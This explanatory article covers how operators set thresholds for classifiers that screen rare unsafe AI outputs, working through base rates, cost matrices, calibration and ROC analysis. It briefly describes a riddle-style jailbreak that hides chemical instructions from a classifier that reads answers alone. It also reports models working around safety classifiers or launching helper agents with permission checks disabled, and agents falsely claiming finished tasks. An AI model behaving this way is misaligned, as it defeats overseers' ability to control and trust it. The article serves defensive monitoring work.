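# Classifiers for rare unsafe AI outputs when the costs of errors are unknown

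## Rare unsafe outputs and what a classifier does with them

An output classifier is a program that screens an AI system's answers and actions and flags those its operator considers unsafe. Most are machine-learning models, usually smaller and cheaper to run than the system they screen. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use classifiers as a second safeguard, in addition to training the model to decline harmful requests. That training does not always work, and some users search for prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around it.

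The classifier gives each output a score, which is higher the more suspicious the output looks. The operator chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every output that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more unsafe outputs but also flags more harmless ones. Choosing a threshold for AI outputs is hard because unsafe outputs are rare, there are few labelled examples, and nobody can say with much confidence how bad it is to miss an unsafe output or flag a harmless one.

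"Unsafe" here means whatever the operator wants flagged, which is partly a matter of policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives an example. The company, which develops the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including many it thought very likely benign. It later narrowed the block but kept it for "dual-use" questions, those that could serve either medicine or weapons. A virologist who asks such a question for good reasons would call the block a false alarm, while Anthropic would call it correct, so any error rate depends on a definition of what should be flagged.

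### What the classifier reads

The simplest approach is to classify each answer on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fails. A user poses a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the model replies in the same language. The reply looks whimsical by itself, but someone who also sees the clues in the question can recognise instructions for making hydrochloric acid. The paper's remedy is a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together and repeats its assessment as the answer grows. Testers paid to break the system found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is about half the rate, though two vulnerabilities are too few for a reliable estimate.

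An agent is an LLM that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client or a payment service. A harmful act by an agent may only be recognizable as harmful from the steps around it, so a classifier needs more than a single step as input. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, score the record of each session once, after it ends. The detector then has every step to work with, but it can't identify a hijacked session until the session is over. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, instead check the output as it is generated and raise an alarm the first time the signal crosses the threshold, so that an operator can still stop the output.

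The same monitor can have very different error rates per step and per run. Suppose a monitor flags an agent's run whenever any one step looks suspicious, and it wrongly flags one safe step in a thousand. If the errors are independent, a safe run of 50 steps has a 4.9% chance of being wrongly flagged. From here on, "output" means whichever unit the operator scores.

### What a flag triggers

When a classifier raises a flag, the system can block the answer or send the request to a weaker model. Anthropic does both, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. It blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. It re-runs requests that look like offensive cybersecurity work on an older, less capable model and tells the user it has done so. An Anthropic developer guide distinguishes these blocks from refusals, in which the model itself declines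 to answer.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that one set of restrictions on Claude Fable 5 weakened the model's answers without notice to the user, and that Anthropic expected this to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Such hidden interventions make a safeguard's errors harder to measure, because users cannot report a mistaken intervention they don't know about.

Milder responses are also possible. In the setting that Abbasi and colleagues study, an alert sends the session to a human analyst. Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that uses little compute in front of one that uses more. In one version of their system, the first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the second, and only the second could trigger a refusal. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes refusing when the classifier's confidence is high and, in borderline cases, generating the answer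 but logging and reviewing it before the user sees it.

The cost ratio is the cost of one missed unsafe output divided by the cost of one false alarm. It depends largely on the response to a flag, because a false alarm that only uses a second of computing does less harm than one that denies a doctor an answer.

### Four outcomes, and why accuracy is useless

If an AI system produces 1,000,000 outputs and 100 are unsafe, the base rate (the share of outputs that are unsafe) is 0.01%. Such a low rate is plausible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring detected the model working around safety classifiers, or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

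Each output ends in one of four ways:

- a catch (true positive): the output is unsafe and the classifier flags it;
- a miss (false negative): the output is unsafe and the classifier lets it through;
- a false alarm (false positive): the output is safe and the classifier flags it;
- a correct pass (true negative): the output is safe and the classifier lets it through.

These counts give three rates. Recall is catches divided by unsafe outputs, the false positive rate is false alarms divided by safe outputs, and precision is catches divided by flags. Papers use different terms and scales. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports a miss rate, which is one minus recall. Schirmer and colleagues call recall "power" and reverse the scale, so that a low score means unsafe.

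The false positive rate is the share of safe outputs that are flagged, which is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false. When nearly all outputs are safe, there are far more safe outputs than flags. A classifier can then wrongly flag only one safe output in two thousand and still be wrong in most of its flags.

Accuracy, the share of all outputs that the classifier gets right, is not a useful measure here. A program that never flags anything is right about 999,900 of the million outputs, so its accuracy is 99.99% even though it catches nothing. A classifier has higher accuracy than that only if it makes more catches than false alarms, which means its precision must exceed 50%. Few classifiers reach that precision when one output in ten thousand is unsafe, so most have lower accuracy than the program that never flags anything.

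### Precision from recall, false positive rate and base rate

Call the number of outputs N, the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. There are N × b unsafe outputs, and the classifier catches a share r of them, which makes N × b × r catches. There are N × (1 − b) safe outputs, and it wrongly flags a share f, which makes N × (1 − b) × f false alarms. Precision is catches divided by catches plus false alarms. N cancels, and this remains:

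precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of correct flags to false alarms equals r / f multiplied by b / (1 − b), where r is the classifier's recall, f is its false positive rate, and b is the base rate of unsafe outputs. Only r / f depends on the classifier. At a base rate of 0.01%, b / (1 − b) is 1/9,999, so r must be about ten thousand times f for half the flags to be correct. With a recall of 60%, that requires a false positive rate of about 0.006%.

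Axelsson (2000) made this point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starting with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, which is the base-rate fallacy.

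Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even with perfect recall, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If recall drops to 70%, that share falls only to about 58%. Precision depends far more on false alarms than on recall because, in the formula, r can rise only to 1, while f can shrink by factors of ten or a hundred. Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

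### One classifier, three thresholds

One classifier scores the million outputs, and the operator considers three thresholds. Each threshold has its own recall and false positive rate, and this pair is called an operating point.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Catches | Misses | False alarms (about) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.05% | 60 | 40 | 500 | 10.7% | 99.95% |
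| Middle | 80% | 0.5% | 80 | 20 | 5,000 | 1.6% | 99.50% |
| Loose | 95% | 5% | 95 | 5 | 50,000 | 0.19% | 95.00% |

The strict threshold is demanding but within reach of current systems, since the final classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tried on production traffic flagged 0.05% of it in total. Even so, about nine in ten flags at that threshold are false. At the loose threshold, a classifier flags more than 500 safe outputs for each unsafe one.

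Whether that matters depends on what a flag triggers. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the strict threshold creates about 47 hours of work, the middle one about 420, and the loose one more than 4,100, which is about two years for one full-time employee. If a flag blocks the answer, the loose threshold wrongly blocks one safe output in twenty. If a flag only sends the output to a better classifier, 50,000 extra checks may be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers++* relies on this approach, with a first stage that needs little compute. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends discussing false positives in relation to the number of harmless cases, so that readers can see the workload.

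Published results often look far better than those in the table, and much of the gap comes from their higher base rates. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of misbehaving agents, reports a monitor with a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, close to the rates for the loose threshold above. Its precision is about 60%, because 8.1% of the test runs are bad. At a base rate of 0.01%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 0.17%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) warns of the base-rate fallacy and then calculates precision at a base rate of 8%, which it treats as realistic. That may be realistic for the unethical behaviour it tests, but it is 800 times the rate in the example.

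*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. When it flags 10% of runs, it finds 72% of the false claims, and half its flags are correct. Those figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim. Even at that comparatively high base rate, the paper recommends the detector only for sorting cases for human review, because 50% precision is too low for automatic action.

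### What the operator does not know

The table assumes knowledge that operators rarely have, most obviously the costs of errors. Anthropic justified its broad biology block by saying that misuse could be catastrophic. That judgement may well be right, but it isn't quantified. There is also no obvious way to quantify the harm of blocking a student's question about cell biology.

The base rate is usually unknown too, and precision is almost proportional to it when unsafe outputs are this rare. The strict threshold would have a precision of 55% if the million outputs contained 1,000 unsafe ones, but only 1.2% if they contained 10. Estimating the base rate by random sampling takes many labels. If the true rate is 0.01%, someone who labels 10,000 random outputs has a 37% chance of finding no unsafe ones. Anthropic's figure of less than 0.01% covers only the cases that its monitoring caught.

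Schirmer and colleagues list the lack of safety labels in deployment among the inherent difficulties of monitoring. An operator at the strict threshold can read all 560 or so flagged outputs and calculate the precision. But the 40 missed unsafe outputs are among more than 999,000 unflagged ones, about one in 25,000, and the operator cannot calculate recall without finding them.

Finally, unsafe outputs may change from month to month. Attackers invent new jailbreaks, agents acquire new tools, and some of the change may be a reaction to the classifier. Safe outputs change too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's system, reports a false positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% on the harder, graduate-level chemistry questions of GPQA. An operator that gains more professional chemists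 as customers could therefore get many more false alarms without changing the threshold.

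## How known costs fix the threshold

An operator who knows what each kind of error costs and how likely each output is to be unsafe can calculate the best threshold. Elkan (2001) sets out the theory in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. For each output, the operator should take the action with the lower expected cost, found by multiplying the cost of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. This can mean treating an output as unsafe even though it is probably safe. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

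### The cost matrix

There are two possible actions and two kinds of output, so there are four costs. Elkan arranges them with the actions as rows and the true state as columns:

| | Output is safe | Output is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | P (correct pass) | M (miss) |
| Flag | A (false alarm) | C (catch) |

The costs need not be money. They can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, and a negative cost is a benefit.

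Elkan calls a matrix reasonable if A is greater than P and M is greater than C, so that a mistake always costs more than the correct decision about the same output. If only the first condition fails, the operator should flag everything. If only the second fails, the operator should flag nothing. The second condition can fail in practice when an alert arrives after an agent has finished doing harm and leads to no repair or ban, because the alert then takes up a reviewer's time without preventing any harm.

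### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that an output is unsafe. Flagging it has an expected cost of p × C + (1 − p) × A, and passing it has an expected cost of p × M + (1 − p) × P. Flagging is the better choice, or an equally good one, when

p × C + (1 − p) × A ≤ p × M + (1 − p) × P

Moving the terms for a safe output to the left and those for an unsafe output to the right gives

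(1 − p) × (A − P) ≤ p × (M − C)

The left side is what a flag is expected to waste, and the right side is what it is expected to save. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ (A − P) / ((A − P) + (M − C))

If correct decisions have zero cost, P and C are zero and the threshold is A / (A + M). Dividing top and bottom by A gives 1 / (1 + k), where k is the cost ratio M / A. A cost ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 9.1%, a ratio of 1,000 gives 0.1%, and a ratio of 100,000 gives 0.001%.

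The threshold applies to the least suspicious output that the operator still flags. At a cost ratio of 1,000, it is worth raising up to 1,000 false alarms to catch one more unsafe output, which means a precision of about 0.1% at the threshold. Precision across all flagged outputs will be higher, because most of them are more suspicious than the borderline ones.

A threshold of 0.001% is below the base rate of 0.01% in the earlier example of a million outputs. An operator with that threshold and no classifier should flag every output, since even an average one is too risky to pass. Flagging everything causes 999,900 false alarms and flagging nothing causes 100 misses, so the two policies are equally costly when a miss costs 9,999 times as much as a false alarm. Above that ratio, a classifier is useful only if it can identify outputs safe enough to let through. Anthropic's original block on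 almost all biology queries looks like a decision of this kind.

### What can change without moving the threshold

The formula contains only differences between costs in the same column. Elkan points out that the threshold therefore stays the same if an operator multiplies all four costs by the same positive number, which is like changing the currency, or adds the same amount to all four, which changes the baseline. Perello Nieto's *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* gives an example in which A is 13, P is −7, M is 3 and C is −2. The threshold is 20 / (20 + 5), or 80%. Adding 7 to every cost and then dividing by 20 gives 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.25, and the threshold is still 80%.

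Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding a constant to only one column doesn't change any decision either. An operator can therefore always set the cost of correct decisions to zero by subtracting P from the first column and C from the second. The effective cost ratio is then (M − C) / (A − P), which replaces k in the short formula.

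This ratio depends on how much harm a flag can still prevent. Suppose a review costs $5 and a miss costs $10,000. If the review prevents all the harm, the cost of a catch, C, is $5, the effective ratio is 1,999 and the threshold is 0.05%. If the alert comes so late that C is $9,000, the ratio falls to 200 and the threshold rises to about 0.5%. The later alert justifies only a tenth as many false alarms, even though the unsafe output is equally bad.

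Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In a well-known German credit dataset, the cost matrix assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to either correct decision. But a refused loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied, so the two refusal costs should be equal. Suppose the bank gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. It gains 4 from lending to four good customers, and loses 4 if it lends to one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each. The difference is 8, but the matrix gives 6. By Ling and Sheng's column rule, this error doesn't affect the threshold, and the bank should still refuse a loan at a one-in-six chance of default. It does distort comparisons of total cost when the mix of customers changes. An operator could make the same mistake when comparing the cost of errors in two months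 with different numbers of unsafe outputs.

The matrix can also have more than two rows. Perello Nieto adds the option to abstain, which for an output classifier could mean sending the output to a human. Suppose again that a review costs $5 and a miss $10,000, that wrongly blocking an output costs $50, and that reviewers make no mistakes. The expected cost is then $10,000 × p for passing an output, $5 for reviewing it and $50 × (1 − p) for blocking it. The cheapest policy is to pass outputs when p is below 0.05%, review them when p is between 0.05% and 90%, and block the rest. These costs would justify the arrangement that *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes.

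### The same rule on the ROC curve

The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show how to find the cheapest point on it. With free correct decisions, a base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, the expected cost per output is

b × (1 − r) × M + (1 − b) × f × A

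Two operating points cost the same if the line between them has the slope

((1 − b) / b) / k

Lines with this slope join points of equal cost. The operating point with the lowest cost is where the line closest to the top left corner touches the curve. The operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as each percentage point added to the false positive rate raises recall by at least as many percentage points as the slope. In Provost and Fawcett's example, safe cases outnumber unsafe ones by five to one, so the slope is 5 when both errors cost the same and 1/5 when a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm.

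At a base rate of 0.01%, the slope is about 1,000 for a cost ratio of 10, about 10 for a ratio of 1,000 and about 0.1 for a ratio of 100,000. Of the three thresholds compared earlier, the strict one has the lowest cost when the ratio is 10, the middle one when it is 1,000 and the loose one when it is 100,000.

The base rate appears in the slope but not in the probability threshold, because it is already part of p. Let L be the likelihood ratio of a score, meaning how many times more common that score is among unsafe outputs than among safe ones. By Bayes' theorem,

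p / (1 − p) = L × b / (1 − b)

At the threshold, the left side is 1 / k. Solving for L gives ((1 − b) / b) / k, which is the slope again. The threshold depends only on the product of the cost ratio and the odds b / (1 − b). Ling and Sheng conclude that doubling the base rate has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. An operator who underestimates each of them by a factor of ten will set a threshold about a hundred times too high.

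### Correcting for a different base rate

Developers often train a classifier on data with far more unsafe examples than real traffic contains, and its probabilities are then too high for real traffic. Elkan proved how to correct them. If unsafe outputs look the same in both populations, and safe outputs do too, L stays the same for every output. Only the base rate changes, from b to b′, so

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

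If half of a classifier's training data is unsafe, the base-rate odds in training are 1 to 1. If 0.01% of outputs in deployment are unsafe, the operator divides the classifier's odds by 9,999. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. A score of 99% becomes about 1%, and only a score of 99.99% becomes 50%.

The operator can also leave the scores alone and move the threshold to match:

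| Cost ratio | Threshold on the true probability | Slope on the ROC curve (about) | Threshold for a classifier trained on half-unsafe data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 90.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 9.1% |

Elkan considers it reasonable to train on equal numbers of safe and unsafe outputs when the base rate is unknown at training time, since the operator can correct for the base rate later. This correction fails if the outputs themselves change, for instance because new customers ask harder chemistry questions.

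### Changing the training data instead

A learning method that aims for accuracy in effect uses a threshold of 50%. Elkan's best-known theorem shows how to make such a method respect costs by changing its training data. If the method uses threshold t₀ and the operator wants threshold t, the operator should multiply the number of safe training examples by

[t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − t₀) / t₀]

This follows from the odds correction, because removing nine-tenths of the safe examples multiplies every output's odds of being unsafe by ten. When t₀ is 50% and correct decisions have no cost, the factor is 1 / k.

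If a training set has 100 unsafe and 999,900 safe outputs, a cost ratio of 1,000 means keeping about 1,000 safe examples, which may be enough to learn from. A ratio of 100,000 means keeping about 10, which is too few. If the learning method accepts weights, the operator can give each safe example a smaller weight instead of deleting data. With either method, the formula applies only if the mix within the safe class stays the same, so it no longer applies if a developer keeps mostly hard negatives (safe outputs that resemble unsafe ones).

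Elkan advised against using his theorem with the standard methods of the time. A Bayesian classifier learns what each class looks like separately, so changing the proportions changes only its estimate of the base rate. Decision trees grow much the same way at any proportions, although pruning can reduce a tree to a single leaf that passes everything when unsafe examples are rare. He recommended training on the data as they are, without pruning, and then applying the threshold formula to the estimated probabilities. Maloof, in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, likewise found that resampling, moving the threshold and adjusting the costs gave classifiers on the same ROC curve. Both wrote about older and simpler methods than the neural networks that now screen AI outputs.

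### Why the probabilities must be right

The threshold formula requires calibrated scores, meaning that a tenth of the outputs scored 10% are unsafe. A classifier can rank outputs perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Elkan mentions naive Bayes, which treats each feature of an example as independent evidence. It tends to rank examples correctly but gives them probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

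This kind of overconfidence causes misses when the threshold is low. Suppose a model's stated odds are the square of the true odds, so that an output with true odds of 1 to 10 of being unsafe gets stated odds of 1 to 100. An operator with a cost ratio of 1,000, who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, should flag any output that is at least 0.1% likely to be unsafe. The operator therefore sets the threshold at stated odds of 1 to 1,000, but these correspond to true odds of about 1 to 32, or a probability of about 3%. The operator ends up flagging outputs as if a miss were only about 32 times as bad as a false alarm.

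Scores can also overstate the risk. If the operator applies the 0.1% threshold to uncorrected scores from the classifier trained on half-unsafe data, even outputs whose true odds of being unsafe are only about 1 to 10 million will be flagged. These probably include most safe outputs.

Measurements of real classifiers suggest that their scores shouldn't be read directly as probabilities. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which are LLMs trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. They computed each probability from the weight the model gave to the words for "safe" and "unsafe". Their main measure was expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Across 12 benchmarks,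 the best model for prompts had an average error of 14.4%, and the best for answers had 11.4%. Several models put most of their predictions at 90% confidence or higher. On a set of jailbreak prompts, one model had a calibration error of 34.9% despite an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8%.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. Even a low calibration error would not be enough. At a base rate of 0.01%, a program that never flags anything and declares every output safe with 100% confidence would have a calibration error of just 0.01%. The classifier has to be well calibrated near the threshold, and checking that takes many labels. Of the outputs correctly scored at 0.1%, only one in a thousand is unsafe, so a reviewer would have to label about 10,000 of them to find ten unsafe ones.

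Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped classify answers. This method multiplies the log odds by a constant fitted to labelled data, so it could exactly undo the squaring in the example above. It can't correct for a wrong base rate, which shifts the log odds by a fixed amount.

An operator can also set the threshold without calibrated probabilities. Elkan suggests finding the score that corresponds to the desired probability by experiment, and Ling and Sheng describe a procedure that tries different thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. This requires scores that rank outputs well and enough labelled unsafe outputs to measure recall at each threshold.

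### Costs that differ between outputs

So far every miss has had the same cost, which is unrealistic for AI outputs. In Elkan's example of card payments, the bank's costs depend on the size of the payment. Approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 0.02x. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. The threshold formula then gives

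p ≥ (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 40%, but a $1,000 payment at about 4%.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that might insult a user or explain how to make a weapon. If missing the insult is 10 times as bad as a false alarm and missing the weapon instructions is 100,000 times as bad, the thresholds are 9.1% and 0.001%. A shared threshold of 0.1% would flag many harmless remarks as insults and let through answers with a 0.05% chance of helping to build a weapon. A single score for "unsafe" can't solve this, because it doesn't separate the probability of an insult from the probability of weapon instructions.

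The operator needs a probability for each kind of harm to add up the expected costs. Suppose an answer has a 1% chance of being an insult and a 0.002% chance of containing weapon instructions. If passing an insult is as bad as 10 false alarms and passing weapon instructions is as bad as 100,000, the expected cost of passing the answer is 0.1 + 2, or 2.1 false alarms. This is more than the cost of one false alarm, so the operator should flag the answer, almost entirely because it might contain weapon instructions. False alarms also differ in cost, because blocking a doctor in an emergency is worse than blocking someone who is idly curious.

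In most applications somebody has to estimate these costs. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, train one model to estimate the probability and another to estimate the cost. They point out that the two quantities are not independent, and that the examples with known costs are not typical of all examples. Economists call the second problem sample selection bias, and Zadrozny and Elkan adapt James Heckman's correction for it. The bias could be severe for AI outputs, because operators learn the cost of a miss mainly from incidents that somebody noticed, and a successful data theft may go unnoticed for a long time.

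### When moving the threshold is not enough

In *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) proved that training a model without regard to costs and adjusting the threshold afterwards is optimal in the limit of unlimited data, if the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. The operator can then change the cost ratio without retraining. If the model isn't flexible enough, its best parameters may depend on the cost ratio, and adjusting the threshold doesn't change the parameters.

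Their illustration uses two overlapping clouds of points with different shapes and a model that can only separate them with a straight line. The best line rotates as the cost ratio changes, and the lines for the two extreme ratios are at right angles. Moving the threshold shifts the line without rotating it. The alternative is to weight each training example by the cost of misclassifying it, so that a limited model is most accurate where errors have the highest cost.

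In a test on 1,000 loan applications to a German bank, with costs that varied by applicant, average earnings were 19.8 Deutsche Marks per applicant with weighting and 3.0 with thresholding. The standard errors were 14.7 and 18.1, so both averages are very uncertain, although the difference was significant in a paired test. On two small medical datasets, weighting helped little.

All of these experiments used linear models. An LLM-based classifier can represent far more complicated patterns, which makes the first condition of the proof more plausible. The condition of unlimited data is a much bigger problem when unsafe outputs are rare. Dmochowski and colleagues note that when one class is rare and costly, the effective sample size is closer to the number of costly examples than to the total. A flexible model may overfit those few examples, and weighting them heavily increases that risk.

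## Choosing a threshold when the costs are unknown

An operator who can't put a number on the cost ratio usually knows something about it, for example that a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm but no more than 10,000 times. That is sometimes enough to choose a threshold, because one threshold can minimize cost over a wide range of ratios. Otherwise the operator needs another rule, and each common rule involves a judgement about which errors matter.

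### Where the cheapest threshold changes

The earlier example had a million outputs, 100 of them unsafe, and three possible thresholds. If a false alarm costs one unit and a miss costs k units, the total costs are

- strict: 500 + 40k
- middle: 5,000 + 20k
- loose: 50,000 + 5k

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 4,500 false alarms and prevents 20 misses, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 225 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 45,000 false alarms and prevents 15 misses, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 3,000 times as bad. The strict threshold is therefore best when the ratio is below 225, the middle one when it is between 225 and 3,000, and the loose one when it is above 3,000.

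An operator who is confident that the ratio lies between 300 and 2,500 can choose the middle threshold without estimating the ratio more precisely. If the range is 100 to 10,000, each of the three thresholds is best for some ratios in it.

Provost and Fawcett recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis. In one version of their five-to-one example, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. A miss therefore costs 10 to 25 times as much as a false alarm, and the same classifier is best across that whole range. In a second example, a miss costs about 1.7 to 10 times as much, and three different classifiers are each best for part of the range.

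A higher base rate has the same effect as a higher cost of a miss. If 1,000 of the million outputs were unsafe, the break-even ratios would fall to about 22 and 300. Uncertainty about the base rate therefore widens the range the operator has to consider.

### The convex hull

Some thresholds never have the lowest total cost, whatever each type of error costs. Suppose the operator considers a fourth threshold with a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 2%. Its cost is about 20,000 + 16k. It beats the middle threshold only if k is above 3,750 and the loose one only if k is below about 2,700, so no value of k makes it the best of the four.

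On a ROC plot, the fourth threshold lies below the straight line that joins the middle and loose ones. Provost and Fawcett call the upper boundary formed by such lines the ROC convex hull. It is shaped like a rubber band stretched over the points from above. A threshold can have the lowest expected cost for some combination of error costs and base rate only if its point lies on the hull.

The same test works for comparing classifiers. Provost and Fawcett plot four classifiers and only two touch the hull, so an operator could discard the other two without knowing anything about costs. When a developer offers a new classifier, the operator only has to check whether it extends the hull.

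An operator can also get error rates between those of two thresholds by choosing between them at random for each output. Applying the loose threshold to a random third of outputs and the middle one to the rest gives a false positive rate of 2% and a recall of 85%, which is better than the fourth threshold. But this is hard to defend to users, because two people who receive the same answer could be treated differently.

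The hull is uncertain when there are few labelled unsafe outputs. If the test set contains 100 unsafe outputs, the difference between 84% and 85% recall is a single output, and the standard error of each estimate is nearly four percentage points, so the operator couldn't reliably tell whether the fourth threshold lies below the line. Choosing the best points on a test set also makes them look better than they are, so Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, recommend testing the selected combination again on fresh data.

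### Cost curves

The ROC curve doesn't show costs directly, because the reader has to judge the slopes of lines by eye. Drummond and Holte therefore plot cost itself. Their horizontal axis combines the base rate b, the cost of a miss M and the cost of a false alarm A in one number:

x = (b × M) / (b × M + (1 − b) × A)

The denominator is the expected cost per output if the classifier gets everything wrong, and x is the share of this cost that comes from misses. The vertical axis shows the classifier's actual cost as a fraction of the same maximum. With recall r and false positive rate f, that is

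y = (1 − r) × x + f × (1 − x)

Each threshold is a straight line from its false positive rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. The middle threshold's line runs from 0.5% to 20%. At any x, the threshold with the lowest line has the lowest cost. The lowest lines together form what Drummond and Holte call the lower envelope, which contains the same information as the convex hull.

Flagging nothing gives a diagonal line that rises from 0 to 1, and flagging everything gives one that falls from 1 to 0. A classifier is worth using only where its line is below both diagonals. In the example, the strict threshold is worse than flagging nothing if k is below about 8, and the loose threshold is worse than flagging everything if k is above about 190,000.

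These limits are easy to overlook. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced a published comparison of resampling methods, which had used a small sonar dataset and cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. At ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, the resulting classifiers were worse than the trivial policies of treating every example the same way. On the same data, they set the threshold of a naive Bayes classifier directly from the costs and base rate. With that threshold, the classifier was far worse than the trivial policies when x was below 0.2 or above 0.7, although better thresholds were available. We would expect this given the earlier warnings about calibration.

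The plot is hard to read when unsafe outputs are very rare. At a base rate of 0.01%, a cost ratio of 225 corresponds to an x of only 2.2%, so the whole range in which the strict threshold is best falls in a narrow strip at the left edge. A plot of cost against k on a logarithmic scale would be easier to read here, although Drummond and Holte consider a logarithmic scale unnecessary.

### What a chosen threshold implies

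An operator can also work backwards from a chosen threshold to find the range of cost ratios that would justify it. The table shows these ranges for the example, and the dollar amounts they imply if a false alarm costs $5 of a reviewer's time.

| Policy | Implied cost ratio | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | below 8 | below about $40 |
| Strict | 8 to 225 | $40 to $1,125 |
| Middle | 225 to 3,000 | $1,125 to $15,000 |
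| Loose | 3,000 to 190,000 | $15,000 to $950,000 |
| Flag everything | above 190,000 | above $950,000 |

Many people find it easier to react to a figure like this than to come up with one. If the unsafe outputs include help with serious crimes, an operator using the strict threshold would have to explain why preventing one unsafe output isn't worth $1,125.

Medical statisticians also infer the relative costs of errors from the threshold applied to a calibrated probability. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues explain in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) that a doctor who treats every patient with at least a 10% risk accepts nine false positives for each true positive at that threshold. By the same reasoning, an operator who leaves a calibrated classifier at the default threshold of 50% treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

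Operators can use implied costs to check whether a choice is consistent with what they believe, but not whether that belief is right. The accuracy of implied costs also depends on the base rate used to calculate them. If only 10 of the million outputs were unsafe, the strict threshold would be cheapest up to a cost ratio of 2,250, or $11,250 per miss.

### Averaging over possible costs

If the range of ratios is too wide to determine a threshold, the operator can assign a probability to each ratio and choose the threshold with the lowest average cost. The costs above are linear in k, so as long as a false alarm costs one unit, the operator needs only the average of k to make this choice.

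The answer still depends on the shape of the distribution. If every ratio between 100 and 10,000 is equally likely, the average ratio is 5,050. The average cost is then 75,250 units for the loose threshold and 106,000 for the middle one. But the operator might think that a ratio between 100 and 1,000 is as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average ratio is then about 2,150, and the middle threshold has the lower average cost, at about 48,000 units compared with 60,700 for the loose one. Both distributions are reasonable ways to express ignorance about the ratio within the same limits.

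The choice of threshold also depends on which of the two costs is uncertain. The calculation so far fixed the cost of a false alarm and varied the cost of a miss. If the operator instead knows what a miss costs but not what a false alarm costs, and again considers every ratio between 100 and 10,000 equally likely, a false alarm costs 1/2,150 of a miss on average. Measured in misses, the middle threshold then costs 20 + 5,000 / 2,150, or about 22.3, and the loose one costs 5 + 50,000 / 2,150, or about 28.3. The middle threshold now has the lower expected cost, although the same distribution of ratios favoured the loose threshold before.

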